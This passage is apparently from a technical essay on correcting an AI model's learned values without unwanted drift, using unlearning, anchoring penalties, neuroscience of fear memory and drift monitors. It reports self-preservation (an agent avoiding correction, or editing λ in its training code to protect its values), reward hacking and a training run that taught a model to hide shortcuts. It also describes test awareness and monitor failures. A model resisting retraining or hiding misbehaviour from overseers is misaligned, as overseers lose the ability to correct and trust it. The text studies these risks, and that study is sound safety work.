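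They first tried to lower the probability of the old images directly, but this failed to remove the concept and damaged the others. They then trained the model to produce substitute images whenever a prompt named the unwanted concept. They combined this with the EWC penalty and with replay, which here means training on the original model's images of the other concepts. The results below are for a model trained to forget airplanes, one of ten classes of small images. The second column gives a standard measure of image quality for the other nine classes, and lower is better.

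| Setting | Image quality of kept classes | Probability a classifier gives "airplane" |
|---|---|---|
| Before forgetting | 9.7 | 98% |
| λ = 1 | 19.3 | 70% |
| λ = 10 | 9.1 | 16% |
| λ = 100 | 8.3 | 24% |
| λ = 10, no replay | 126 | 74% |

Leaving out replay did far more harm than weakening the anchor tenfold. For the paramedic correction, this is another reason to include ordinary conversations in the training data instead of relying on importance weights alone.

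Importance weights help more when the old data are no longer available. In *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025) removed the influence of 50 recordings from a model that recognises emotions in speech, using only those recordings and altered copies of them. Adding EWC raised average recall on the remaining data from 0.651 to 0.860, while recall on the removed recordings stayed below chance. A method that could also train on the remaining data reached 0.996. The paper is inconsistent about whether important weights get a stronger or weaker penalty, so we can't tell from this result why the penalty helped.

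Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use importance weights to scale the change to each weight instead of penalising it. They train a copy of the original model on only the data to forget, record how far each weight moves, and subtract that movement from the full model. They then multiply each weight's subtraction by

F_forget / (F_forget + F_retain)

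A weight with importance 9 for the unwanted data and 4 for the rest, as in the overlap example, gets 69% of the full change. On a set of questions about invented authors, this scaling doubled a 1-billion-parameter model's score for reproducing the answers it was meant to keep, from 0.207 to 0.414. But a model trained only on those answers scored 0.748, which means much of the damage to them remained. The scaled model's score for the answers it was meant to forget also rose slightly, from 0.059 to 0.080.

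In *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026) argue, as Ning and colleagues do, that shared weights make importance a poor guide to what can safely change. Their method instead starts the change in directions where the model's internal states vary a lot on text to forget and little on text to keep, then penalises any overlap with the main directions of the text to keep.

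The tests used questions about biological and cyber weapons, where lower accuracy means better unlearning, and every method had to keep at least 95% of the model's general ability. With one unlearning loss, plain training cut accuracy from 54.6% to 47.7%, two methods based on Fisher information cut it to 50.2% and 38.1%, and the new method cut it to 35.1%. With another loss, the Fisher methods reached 48.8% and 51.0%, and the new method reached 41.4%. These results favour working with internal states, but they don't prove that the Fisher methods did worse because of shared weights.

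### Someone has to say where the value's scope ends

All these methods need someone to specify in advance what to release and what to keep. Huszár's method needs a dataset that contains the value and nothing else, and a prompt-by-prompt release needs a list of prompts. Users of Heng and Soh's method have to name both the concept to forget and its substitute. Xiao and colleagues warn that their method may work less well if the samples of text to forget and text to keep are unrepresentative.

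The boundary is also rarely as sharp as the methods assume. When Heng and Soh removed one celebrity from an image generator, pictures of similar celebrities changed slightly. Their method worked less well on nudity, because a prompt can evoke it without naming it, for example through an artist's style. Health information can also come up without being named, since a question about someone's absence from work can be a question about illness.

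For the paramedic correction, the overseers would have to decide whether the release covers a nurse on the phone, a neighbour giving first aid, or a caller who only claims to be a paramedic. If they wrongly include such callers, even a mistaken reward of 0.3 for answering them would push disclosure towards 100%. If the release wrongly leaves out paramedics who write in Spanish, for example, the full penalty of β = 0.5 holds disclosure to them at 0.7%, even with a reward of 1.

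A small penalty inside the released area makes the first error less harmful. At β = 0.1, the correction still reaches its target, and disclosure to false paramedics stays at 2% if the network can distinguish them from real ones. The second error has no such remedy, and the overseers will find it only if they test emergencies they left off their list.

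## Anchored values in a brain-like system, and how brains revise consolidated memories

Until now the trainers have chosen what the assistant learns from and when the corrective training ends. They have only part of that choice when a system keeps learning from its own actions, because its behaviour determines what it experiences next. Brains learn this way, and they also protect some of what they have learned against later change.

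Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn roughly as a human brain does, into two parts. The learning subsystem builds a model of the world and a value function, which estimates how good or bad each thought or plan is. The steering subsystem supplies the rewards. Its designers write it, and it does not learn. In people, the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the rewards, which are negative for pain and positive for eating when hungry.

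Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, distinguishes two kinds of learning in a brain-like system. One updates the world model without changing what a person wants, as when they hear that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the other changes their desires, as when they try a new activity and enjoy it. The second kind uses temporal-difference learning or something like it, which keeps moving the value function towards the rewards the person receives.

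### An anchored value may never change sign

Let V be the assistant's estimate of how good it is to withhold health information in an emergency. It starts at V₀ = +1, because the assistant learned the rule in ordinary conversation. Each time the assistant refuses to tell a paramedic about a user's medication, the steering subsystem issues a reward of r = −1. If the designers have anchored the value function to its earlier state, each of these experiences moves V down the slope of

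½(V − r)² + (λ/2)(V − V₀)²

The slope is zero at

V = (r + λV₀) / (1 + λ)

This is a weighted average of the reward and the old value, with the old value counting λ times as much. At λ = 0.5, V settles at −0.33, so the assistant comes to dislike withholding. At λ = 2, it settles at +0.33. For any λ of 1 or more, V never drops below zero, and the assistant keeps approving of a refusal that gets a bad reward every time.

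With a learning rate of 0.1, V turns negative after 7 emergencies if there is no anchor and after 15 at λ = 0.9. At λ = 1, V never turns negative, however many emergencies occur, because every update applies the penalty again. If the anchor instead stood for a fixed amount of old evidence, as in the Bayesian reading of EWC, V after n emergencies would be (nr + λV₀)/(n + λ). An anchor equivalent to 100 old experiences would then let V turn negative at the 101st emergency.

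The problem is worse when the relevant experiences are rare. Suppose the penalty acts on every update, but only a fraction f of updates involve emergencies. V then settles near (fr + λV₀)/(f + λ), which is negative only if λ is smaller than f. If one update in a thousand involves an emergency, λ has to be below 0.001.

### An agent can avoid the experiences that would correct it

An agent that acts in the world can change f. If it foresees that an experience would change its desires, it may avoid that experience, which Byrnes calls deliberate incomplete exploration. For example, he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. For the designers, this behaviour is good if the agent's desires are the ones they wanted and bad if those desires are mistaken.

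The assistant could have the same effect without any foresight. If it learns that emergencies go badly and passes nine out of ten to a human operator, f falls tenfold, and so does the largest λ that allows the correction. It then seldom handles emergencies, which adds to the problem that a model under a KL penalty seldom tries the right reply.

A more capable agent might also prefer to keep its present values. Byrnes describes a man years into a nuclear disarmament project who refuses a drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is, because the project would suffer. In an earlier post, *Plan for mediocre alignment*, Byrnes explains that an agent judges a proposed change to itself with its current value function. An assistant that valued medical privacy and judged changes this way would give a low rating to a plan to let its overseers teach it to disclose medical information.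 An agent with access to the training code could also protect its values by changing λ or the learning rate, which are set there.

Byrnes considers this a very strong default but not inevitable. People often welcome changes in their desires over the decades and think of themselves as older and wiser. One reader of the post replied that this may not carry over to much more intelligent systems, since most people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The reader also pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had tried and failed to design a stable motivation without this incentive.

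The reader also distinguished immediate reactions from preferences about how the whole future goes. Someone who dislikes a smelly passage on the way to work will happily wear a mask, because the dislike gives them no reason to preserve the dislike itself. On this view, an assistant that felt reluctant only when disclosing users' records would not resist retraining, but one that wanted those records to stay private for years would. But the reader mainly worried that a system with long-term goals will plan around its immediate reactions. Byrnes lists a similar danger in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where desires about outcomes gradually squash desires such as honesty and helpfulness. So immediate reactions may be the easiest values to correct and also the ones that most need an anchor.

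### Sculpting desires too much or too little

Byrnes calls the process by which rewards shape desires "sculpting". Too much sculpting makes the value function fit the reward function so closely that it also fits the reward function's mistakes. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, an AGI might learn to get approval by threatening people's families. This is reward hacking, which Byrnes mostly calls specification gaming. He thinks it is hard to avoid because the learning algorithm constantly pushes towards it.

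As a remedy, Byrnes is more interested in blocking particular desire updates in particular situations than in switching off all desire learning after a set time, which he thinks would be too crude. One of his examples is human compassion. He hypothesizes that the brain has a learned detector for other people, which updates only when the senses pick up a real person. At other times the detector still works but doesn't learn, so people go on caring about absent friends instead of gradually learning that hurting them carries no penalty.

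This is selective release by situation. The assistant's designers could do something similar by letting the value of withholding change only in emergencies that a hospital later confirmed. A caller's claim to be a paramedic would then not be enough to change it.

The mechanism can also trap a bad value. If the mere thought of a spider causes strong arousal, the reaction seems to confirm itself, and thousands of encounters with harmless spiders may not change it. Byrnes takes this example from Scott Alexander's essay on "trapped priors". In the formula above, if half of the reward the agent feels comes from its own expectation, V, the largest λ that allows a change of sign falls from 1 to 0.5.

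Byrnes sees two other dangers in too little sculpting. The minor one is path-dependence, where the desires that get locked in may depend on the order of training, or even on the random seed. The major one is that desires attach to concepts, and concepts change as the system learns. People feel that "human flourishing" extends naturally to new cases because they consult their own sense of what is good each time. An AGI without human-like social instincts would have nothing equivalent to consult. A soft anchor on the value function doesn't solve this, because it limits changes to the value but not to the concept. If the assistant comes to count shopping lists as health information, its rule about health information will cover them too, and the anchor will apply no penalty.

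The reader who gave the example of the smelly passage also objected that "too much" and "too little" suggest a happy medium, when a system can have both problems at once. This can happen with the anchored value function. Suppose the steering subsystem mistakenly gives a reward of −0.3 whenever the assistant refuses to tell an employer about a user's illness. That refusal keeps its positive value only if λ is above 0.3, and the paramedic correction needs λ below 1, so any value between 0.3 and 1 works for both. If the mistaken reward is −1, the refusal needs λ above 1, so no single λ works for both.

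Byrnes regards the KL penalty as generally unrelated to his subject, because it restrains behaviour and he is concerned with desires, which can exist without affecting behaviour. For example, he wants to visit Paris, but that desire had probably never affected anything he did until he wrote about it. He also expects a useful AGI to invent strategies nobody has tried, which a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would prevent. An anchor on the value function avoids this objection because it restrains what the system wants but leaves it free to find new ways of getting it.

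Byrnes's doubts about ordinary regularisation, such as early stopping and weight decay, are more of a problem. Those methods help when the intended desire is simpler than the alternatives. He doubts that "don't be misleading" is simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", and he expects a system to learn the second desire first. An anchor would then preserve the wrong desire from the start.

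Other replies questioned how much depends on the steering subsystem. One reader argued that people absorb much of their morality from culture, and that models such as Claude Opus already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes agreed that today's language models are basically fine, which he attributed to their training on human text, but he expects future systems to rely on such text much less, or not at all. Another reader suggested raising an AGI through a curriculum, as people raise children. Byrnes answered that no curriculum can make up for a bad reward function, partly because a system that keeps learning will eventually learn from the real world, which its designers don't control.

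### Extinguished fears come back

Byrnes notes that undoing a trapped fear may take carefully designed exposure therapy. Researchers study the same process in the laboratory with fear conditioning. A rat hears a tone, receives a shock to its feet, and afterwards freezes when it hears the tone. If the tone then plays many times without a shock, the freezing fades, a process called extinction.

Quirk (2002), in *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting*, gave rats 7 conditioning trials and, an hour later, 20 extinction trials. He tested them after delays of up to 14 days. Freezing gradually returned and reached 100% by day 10. But the rats lost their fear faster in a second round of extinction, so they had kept some memory of the first.

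Fear can also return after an unexpected shock, or through renewal, when the animal leaves the place where the fear was extinguished. In *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, rats learned a fear in one setting, underwent extinction in another, and were tested either in the original setting or in a third. Fear returned strongly in both test settings, whether extinction had begun 1 day or 27 days after conditioning.

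Extinction resembles a correction made while the anchor stays fixed, because in both cases the new behaviour holds while the training signal is fresh and slips back once the signal stops. But a quadratic penalty leaves each weight with one value, somewhere between the old and the new, whereas Quirk's rats seem to have kept two competing memories. Those memories may not be completely separate. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating*, a 2020 review, points out that fear often returns only in part and that extinction seems to weaken some of the synapses behind the original memory.

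A test straight after training would have missed the relapse in Quirk's rats. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 242 studies and reports a usual delay of about 24 hours before testing. For the assistant, the equivalent of a delayed test would be to repeat the emergency tests after later rounds of training on other things.

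### A reminder can make a stored memory changeable again

New memories are fragile until the brain consolidates them, which requires neurons to make new proteins. EWC is named after this consolidation process. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) found in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* that recalling an old memory can make it fragile again. They conditioned rats to fear a tone, waited 1 or 14 days, played the tone once as a reminder, and infused anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein synthesis, into the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. The rats later showed little fear of the tone. The drug had no such effect without the reminder, or when infused six hours after it. After recall, the brain has to store the memory again, a process called reconsolidation.

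This is the closest parallel in the brain to selective release. The reminder loosens one memory for a few hours and leaves the others protected. With merged weight penalties, the trainer needs separate records to find the health rule's share of the stiffness, whereas in the rat the tone is enough to pick out the memory. But the drug only erases the memory, and a correction has to install a new value.

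A reminder can also release the wrong memory. In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, animals learned to fear a place, and some then went through extinction. All returned to the place briefly and received a drug that blocks protein synthesis. The animals without extinction lost their fear, as in the earlier work. In the others, fear came back because the drug had disrupted the memory of extinction. Which memory a reminder releases seems to depend on which one the animal is expressing at the time. Similarly, an assistant corrected twice could lose the first correction if the second release lifted the protection from it.

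Some memories do not become open to change when they are recalled. In *Using Extinction-Renewal to Circumvent the Memory Strength Boundary Condition*, Campbell, Kochli and colleagues (2021) start from the finding that strong memories resist reconsolidation. They produced a strong memory by pairing a tone with a shock ten times. *Fear not*, a review of fear memory research, lists a memory's age as another possible limit. Both limits look like a higher penalty strength in a soft anchor. However, researchers infer them mainly from cases in which a drug failed to work, and a badly chosen reminder would produce the same failure.

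One theory is that a memory can be changed only when the reminder surprises the animal. The brain's rule would then be similar to HyPO's, which removes the anchor wherever new data contradict the reference policy. The evidence in people is shaky. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, tried to repeat their own laboratory's finding that a single surprise, followed by the drug propranolol, weakens a fear. They found no such effect, though other problems with the data make the result hard to interpret.

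### Perineuronal nets protect fear memories from erasure

In rats younger than about three weeks, extinction seems to erase fear permanently. Fear memories become resistant to erasure at about the age when perineuronal nets, mesh-like structures around some neurons, appear in the amygdala. *Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure* (Gogolla et al., 2009) linked this resistance to the nets. When the researchers dissolved the nets in adult mice with the enzyme chondroitinase ABC, extinction could erase fears the mice learned afterwards. The enzyme also breaks down related material outside the nets, but *Selective Disruption of Perineuronal Nets in Mice Lacking Crtl1* (2023) reported a similar result in mice with a genetic change that disrupts the nets specifically.

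Dissolving the nets and removing the anchor both strip protection from a whole region at once, but they differ in when they work. *Perineuronal Nets in the CNS*, a 2024 review, reports that the enzyme worked only if the mice received it before they learned the fear. It made no difference when given after the fear training but before extinction. The review suggests that the nets affect how the brain first encodes a memory. A trainer who sets λ to zero, by contrast, frees every weight immediately, including those that encode old values. If artificial systems worked like the mice, developers would have to decide before teaching a value whether it should be correctable.

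### Retrieval before extinction, and its failed replications

Monfils, Cowansage and colleagues (2009), in *Extinction-reconsolidation boundaries*, proposed a way to rewrite a fear without drugs. They played rats a single tone as a reminder, then began ordinary extinction after a break, while the memory was supposedly still open to change. Fear did not return a month later, after unexpected shocks, or in a new place. It did return in rats whose extinction fell outside the window of about six hours. The researchers proposed that the rats trained within the window had stored "this tone is safe" in the original memory instead of in a competing one.

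This would be selective release followed by re-centering. The reminder makes one memory changeable, extinction changes it, and the brain then protects the new version. The relapses that follow ordinary extinction should disappear, just as moving the reference policy removes the pull back towards refusing paramedics.

In *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, Schiller, Monfils and colleagues (2009) reported the same effect in people. Participants saw blue and yellow squares, and a mild shock to the wrist followed one of the colours on 37.5% of trials. The next day, all three groups went through extinction. One group saw the colour paired with the shock once, ten minutes beforehand, another saw it six hours beforehand, and the third had no reminder. A day later, fear had returned in every group except the ten-minute one, and a smaller follow-up after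 a year found a similar pattern.

The strongest attempt to replicate that result failed. Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, registered their plan in advance and repeated the main comparison with 62 people in each group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting the average effect in earlier human studies. They measured fear as the sweating response to the colour paired with shocks minus the response to the other colour, on a scale where 1 is roughly a person's average response to the shock itself.

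| Fear response | Reminder before extinction | No reminder |
|---|---|---|
| End of extinction, day 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| First trial, day 3 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| End of second extinction, day 3 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| After unexpected shocks, day 3 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Fear came back in both groups, and if anything slightly more in the group with the reminder. Chalkia and colleagues also found that the original paper had misreported how it excluded participants. An addendum in 2018 gave new criteria, but 3 of the people included in the original study failed them and 9 of those excluded met them. The replication itself excluded 82 of its 246 recruits from the analysis because they had not clearly learned the fear, so its result applies only to people who had.

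*Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size* (2020) tested a version of the procedure in which each person learned to fear two cues and received a reminder of only one. Fear of both cues returned equally, as measured by pupil size in 66 participants and sweating in 68.

Some evidence for the effect remains. In *Learned together, extinguished apart*, 12 rats that saw a light as a reminder before extinction showed no significant return of fear 24 days later, while 10 rats without the reminder showed a significant return. With only 12 animals, a non-significant result is weak evidence that no fear returned. A 2016 meta-analysis that Chalkia and colleagues summarise found no significant benefit for fear in animals, a small to moderate one for fear in humans, and a large one for animals' memories of rewards. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which often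 means that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

Even when the reminder method works, it may not rewrite the original memory. In *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear*, Cahill and colleagues (2018) gave rats a drug meant to stop the memory from destabilizing, and the reminder still helped. It also helped when it was paired with a shock, so that nothing surprised the rats. They suggest that the reminder just strengthens extinction. *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* reached the opposite conclusion. If Cahill and colleagues are right, the method resembles stronger corrective training against a fixed anchor and no longer parallels re-centering.

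*The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman et al., 2017) offers a theory that could explain some of the conflicting results. It treats memory as inference about hidden causes. An animal revises an old memory if it attributes a new experience to the same cause, and stores a separate memory if it infers a different one. Small differences in timing or procedure could change which cause the animal infers.

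A therapist treating a phobia wants the first outcome. The paramedic correction needs the second, because the health rule was right in ordinary conversation and emergencies are a different situation. Renewal is a relapse for the phobic patient, but it would be correct behaviour in the assistant, because the old rule should return once the emergency is over.

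## Telling a wanted correction from unwanted drift

Neither kind of anchor records what people want, so before moving or releasing one, a trainer needs another way to tell whether a change is the one the overseers asked for.

### A correction and a leak can be equally far from the anchor

Suppose emergencies make up 1% of the assistant's prompts. The paramedic correction has a reverse KL divergence of 5.9 nats on each emergency prompt, or 0.059 nats averaged over all prompts. Now suppose training goes wrong, so that the assistant still refuses paramedics but becomes slightly less discreet in every ordinary conversation. Its rate of disclosing health information in those conversations could rise from 0.1% to about 2.6% with the same average divergence.

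In a million prompts, the correction adds about 9,000 disclosures to paramedics, while the leak adds about 25,000 to employers, relatives and anyone else who asks. The KL penalty is the same for both, so a trainer who loosens it enough to allow the correction also allows the leak. A quadratic penalty has the same problem, because it penalizes moving a weight by 0.5 equally in either direction.

Automatic gates can have the same weakness. Jeon and colleagues set a limit of 0.002 nats per token for moving the reference policy, which allows 0.2 nats over a 100-token reply. If one token decides whether the assistant discloses, that is enough for disclosure in about 6% of all conversations, provided the scoring procedure misses the leak. Bhatia and colleagues measured drift magnitude and drift time for each topic. These measures also show how far and how soon a value moved, but not whether anyone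 wanted the change.

### What makes a change a correction

A change is a correction only if someone responsible for the assistant authorised it. Neither a batch of training data nor a high score from an automated judge counts as authorisation. If nobody decided that the assistant should tell paramedics about medication, a rise in such disclosures is drift, even if everyone later agrees that it was good.

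The overseers also have to write down the target and scope, including the borderline cases, before training starts. If they write the scope afterwards, they can stretch it to cover whatever happened.

The remaining criteria can be measured. Behaviour should change where the overseers predicted, including in emergencies absent from the training data, and any change elsewhere should be no larger than the noise between training runs.

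A result can meet some of these criteria and not others. If disclosure to paramedics reaches only 60% and nothing else changes, the correction is incomplete but harmless. If it reaches 90% but disclosure to employers rises too, the correction has also caused an unwanted change, and the overseers shouldn't excuse that change because the intended one succeeded.

### Predicting side effects before training

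Even a reward that is right in every case can change values it never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. For a trait that depends only on the text of the prompt and reply, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly a reply shows the trait, ω is the factor by which training multiplies the reply's probability, and Cov is the covariance of s and ω. A trait becomes more common if the replies that show it become more likely, even if the reason is something other than the trait.

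Suppose 80% of the assistant's replies that name the medication also volunteer an unrelated diagnosis. If the share of emergency replies that name the medication rises from 0.1% to 90%, the share that reveal the diagnosis rises from 0.08% to 72%, although nobody rewarded revealing the diagnosis. A test that checked only for the name of the medication would miss this increase.

Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The Price equation closely accounted for the change, but it needs the model's probabilities before and after each update, so it measures side effects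 as they happen rather than forecasting them.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two quantities to forecast how training will change a behaviour. These are how common the behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. In each batch, the behaviour gains weight in proportion to their product. This method predicted the effects of training more accurately than the starting frequency alone. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

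Before training, the assistant's overseers could make a rough forecast by writing a few dozen replies that tell an employer about an illness and running them through the scoring procedure. If those replies score higher than refusals, the overseers should expect such disclosures to become more common with training, and they can fix the scoring first.

### Testing whether anything else moved

Suppose the overseers have 1,000 prompts in which an employer tries to find out about a user's illness. The old assistant discloses in 5 of them and the corrected one in 60. (The old rate of 0.5% is higher than the 0.1% used earlier because these prompts are deliberately tempting.) The standard error of the difference is

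√( 0.005 × 0.995 / 1000 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 1000 ) = 0.0078

The rise of 0.055 is seven times as large and would almost never occur by chance. The correction fails no matter how well the assistant now treats paramedics.

Showing that nothing has changed is harder. With 1,000 prompts for each model, a test at the usual 5% level would miss a rise from 0.5% to 1% about three times in four. "No significant difference" is a poor rule for accepting a correction because the easiest way to satisfy it is to run a small test. The overseers should instead decide in advance how large a rise they would tolerate, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. In the table below, they tolerate a rise of 1 percentage point, and each row uses 1,000 prompts per model.

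| Improper disclosure | Before | After | Rise in standard errors | Top of 90% interval for the rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness, to employers | 0.5% | 6.0% | 7.0 | 6.8 points | fails |
| Illness, to relatives | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.2 | 1.2 points | undecided |
| Financial records | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.6 points | passes |

The result for relatives is not statistically significant, but it isn't a pass either. If the rates stayed the same with 4,000 prompts per model, the top of the interval would fall to 0.8 points and the correction would pass.

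These standard errors assume that the prompts are independent. If the 1,000 employer prompts were ten rewordings of each of 100 questions, and answers to rewordings of the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the rise would be only three standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) avoids this mistake by treating each question and its rewordings as one unit.

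Training runs also differ by chance. In an extreme case, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained a small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting it choose its own rewards. The runs ended with different personas, including a Party loyalist and one that loved the universe. Ordinary fine-tuning is probably much steadier, and Kaplan's repeated runs agreed within their margins of error. But the overseers should still measure this noise by training control models without the corrective examples, each with a different random seed. If the employer rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between one corrected run and one control run would have a standard error of 1.6 points. A rise of 5.5 points would still be 3.4 standard errors.

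Testing many values produces false alarms. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audits open models for 53 traits. If the overseers tested that many at the 5% level, an unchanged assistant would fail two or three tests by chance. Requiring a difference of about 3.3 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the tests near 5%, but makes small unwanted drift harder to detect.

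### Behavioural probes depend on the setting

A behavioural probe is a question, asked before and after training, that reveals how a model tends to act. Kaplan first tested whether such probes detect differences when the model hasn't changed, by sampling 40 model configurations twice and comparing the two sets of answers from each. On questions about self-interest, the difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, as chance would predict. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers rather than from the AI that scored them, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better scorer.

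Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice. The share of subtly harmful answers in the training data ranged from none to all. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model declined to expand its own resources or influence, compared with a control trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
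|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the control, but with reasoning off it scored 30 points worse. A developer who tested only the default setting would have missed this drift, which could have appeared as soon as an operator turned off reasoning to save money. Developers can also miss a change if they look only at an overall score. In a preliminary run across seven dimensions of alignment, self-interest changed but the total score did not.

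The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude Opus that Anthropic deliberately trained on its worst environments, which encouraged cheating. At first it refused to help with a terrorist plot, as the ordinary model did. It stopped refusing when researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. The assistant's overseers should vary who is asking, why, and whether the assistant is chatting or using tools.

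Behavioural probes are even weaker when a model suspects it is being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that six models suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one OpenAI test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real coding sessions.

### Comparing the network before and after training

A trainer who can read the model's internal activity can look for changes that don't show up in its answers. One method uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025. Each vector is a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to a character trait. Lambert notes that trainers can extract these vectors automatically from a description of the trait, and can also add one to the model's activity during fine-tuning to reduce the pressure on the weights to shift in that direction.

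Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that embodied it and five that contradicted it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. The difference between the model's average internal states under the two sets of prompts gave that trait's direction. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average state had moved along each direction. They then used a statistical model fitted to earlier runs to predict the rate of misaligned answers from those seven measurements.

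The monitor was tested on 468 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In 217 of them, the rate of emergent misalignment was above 6%, the threshold for counting a checkpoint as dangerous.

| What the monitor measured | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along one "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
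| Distance moved by the internal state | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Overall size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Distance alone, which is roughly what an anchor penalises, was a much worse guide than direction. Measuring the weight change layer by layer was better, but still missed 17.1%. In a separate test, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The sensible answers moved a Llama model 72% as far as the dangerous ones. But across four models, training on the sensible answers produced misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for training on the dangerous ones.

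The monitor rarely gave early warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where behaviour crossed the threshold. It also transferred poorly to some new settings. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers refitted it, and then missed 16.4%. It was unreliable for models that were already misaligned when training began. All of these tests used supervised fine-tuning, so the monitor might not work as well with reinforcement learning.

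None of the seven traits is discretion about health, so to monitor the paramedic correction, the overseers would need to extract a direction for it, then calibrate the monitor on copies of the assistant deliberately trained to leak. They should also label the result carefully. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), fine-tuning on human advice moved a model 1.5 standard deviations along a direction labelled "evil" and 2.4 along another labelled "impolite". The paper warns that such labels are not independent psychological assessments, and the model may simply have become blunter.

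As the weights change, a direction can also stop representing the same trait. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by training only the layers after the one they measured, but that limits which parts of the network a correction can change.

Drift can also be examined without a list of traits. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal state on each prompt before and after narrow fine-tuning. They found the main directions of change on the training prompts, then measured how much of the change on other prompts those directions could reproduce. The match was moderate to high. For the paramedic correction, the overseers would hope for a poor match between the changes on emergency prompts and those on employer prompts. A good match would show them where to test behaviour more thoroughly, though it wouldn't prove a leak.

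### Google's model mentioned shortcuts less but took more of them

A change can look like a correction because training has altered the measurement. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%. A reviewer who saw only that figure would probably have concluded that the penalty was working.

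But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a further finding from Google's safety report, that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were later 126, and the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

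This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had reported a similar result a year and a half earlier. Penalising a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent.

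The penalty at Google should have targeted the model's shortcuts, but it acted on what the model wrote about them. The assistant's trainers could make the same mistake by rewarding it for writing "this caller is a verified paramedic" before it discloses information. It might then learn to write that sentence about employers. The overseers should therefore judge the correction by at least one measure not used in training, such as whether information reached the wrong person in a scripted scenario.

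### Mistaken approvals, small steps and unplanned improvements

Authorised changes can be mistaken. The original health rule was authorised, and it left paramedics without an answer. These criteria only establish whether the overseers got the change they asked for, so deciding whether they should have asked for it takes separate evidence, such as advice from paramedics and patients or a trial with a limited group of users. The overseers should also keep a copy of the old system. Training the assistant back from 90% disclosure to 0.1% would take another shift of 9.1 nats, whereas restoring a saved copy takes no training, though it also discards any useful changes made since.

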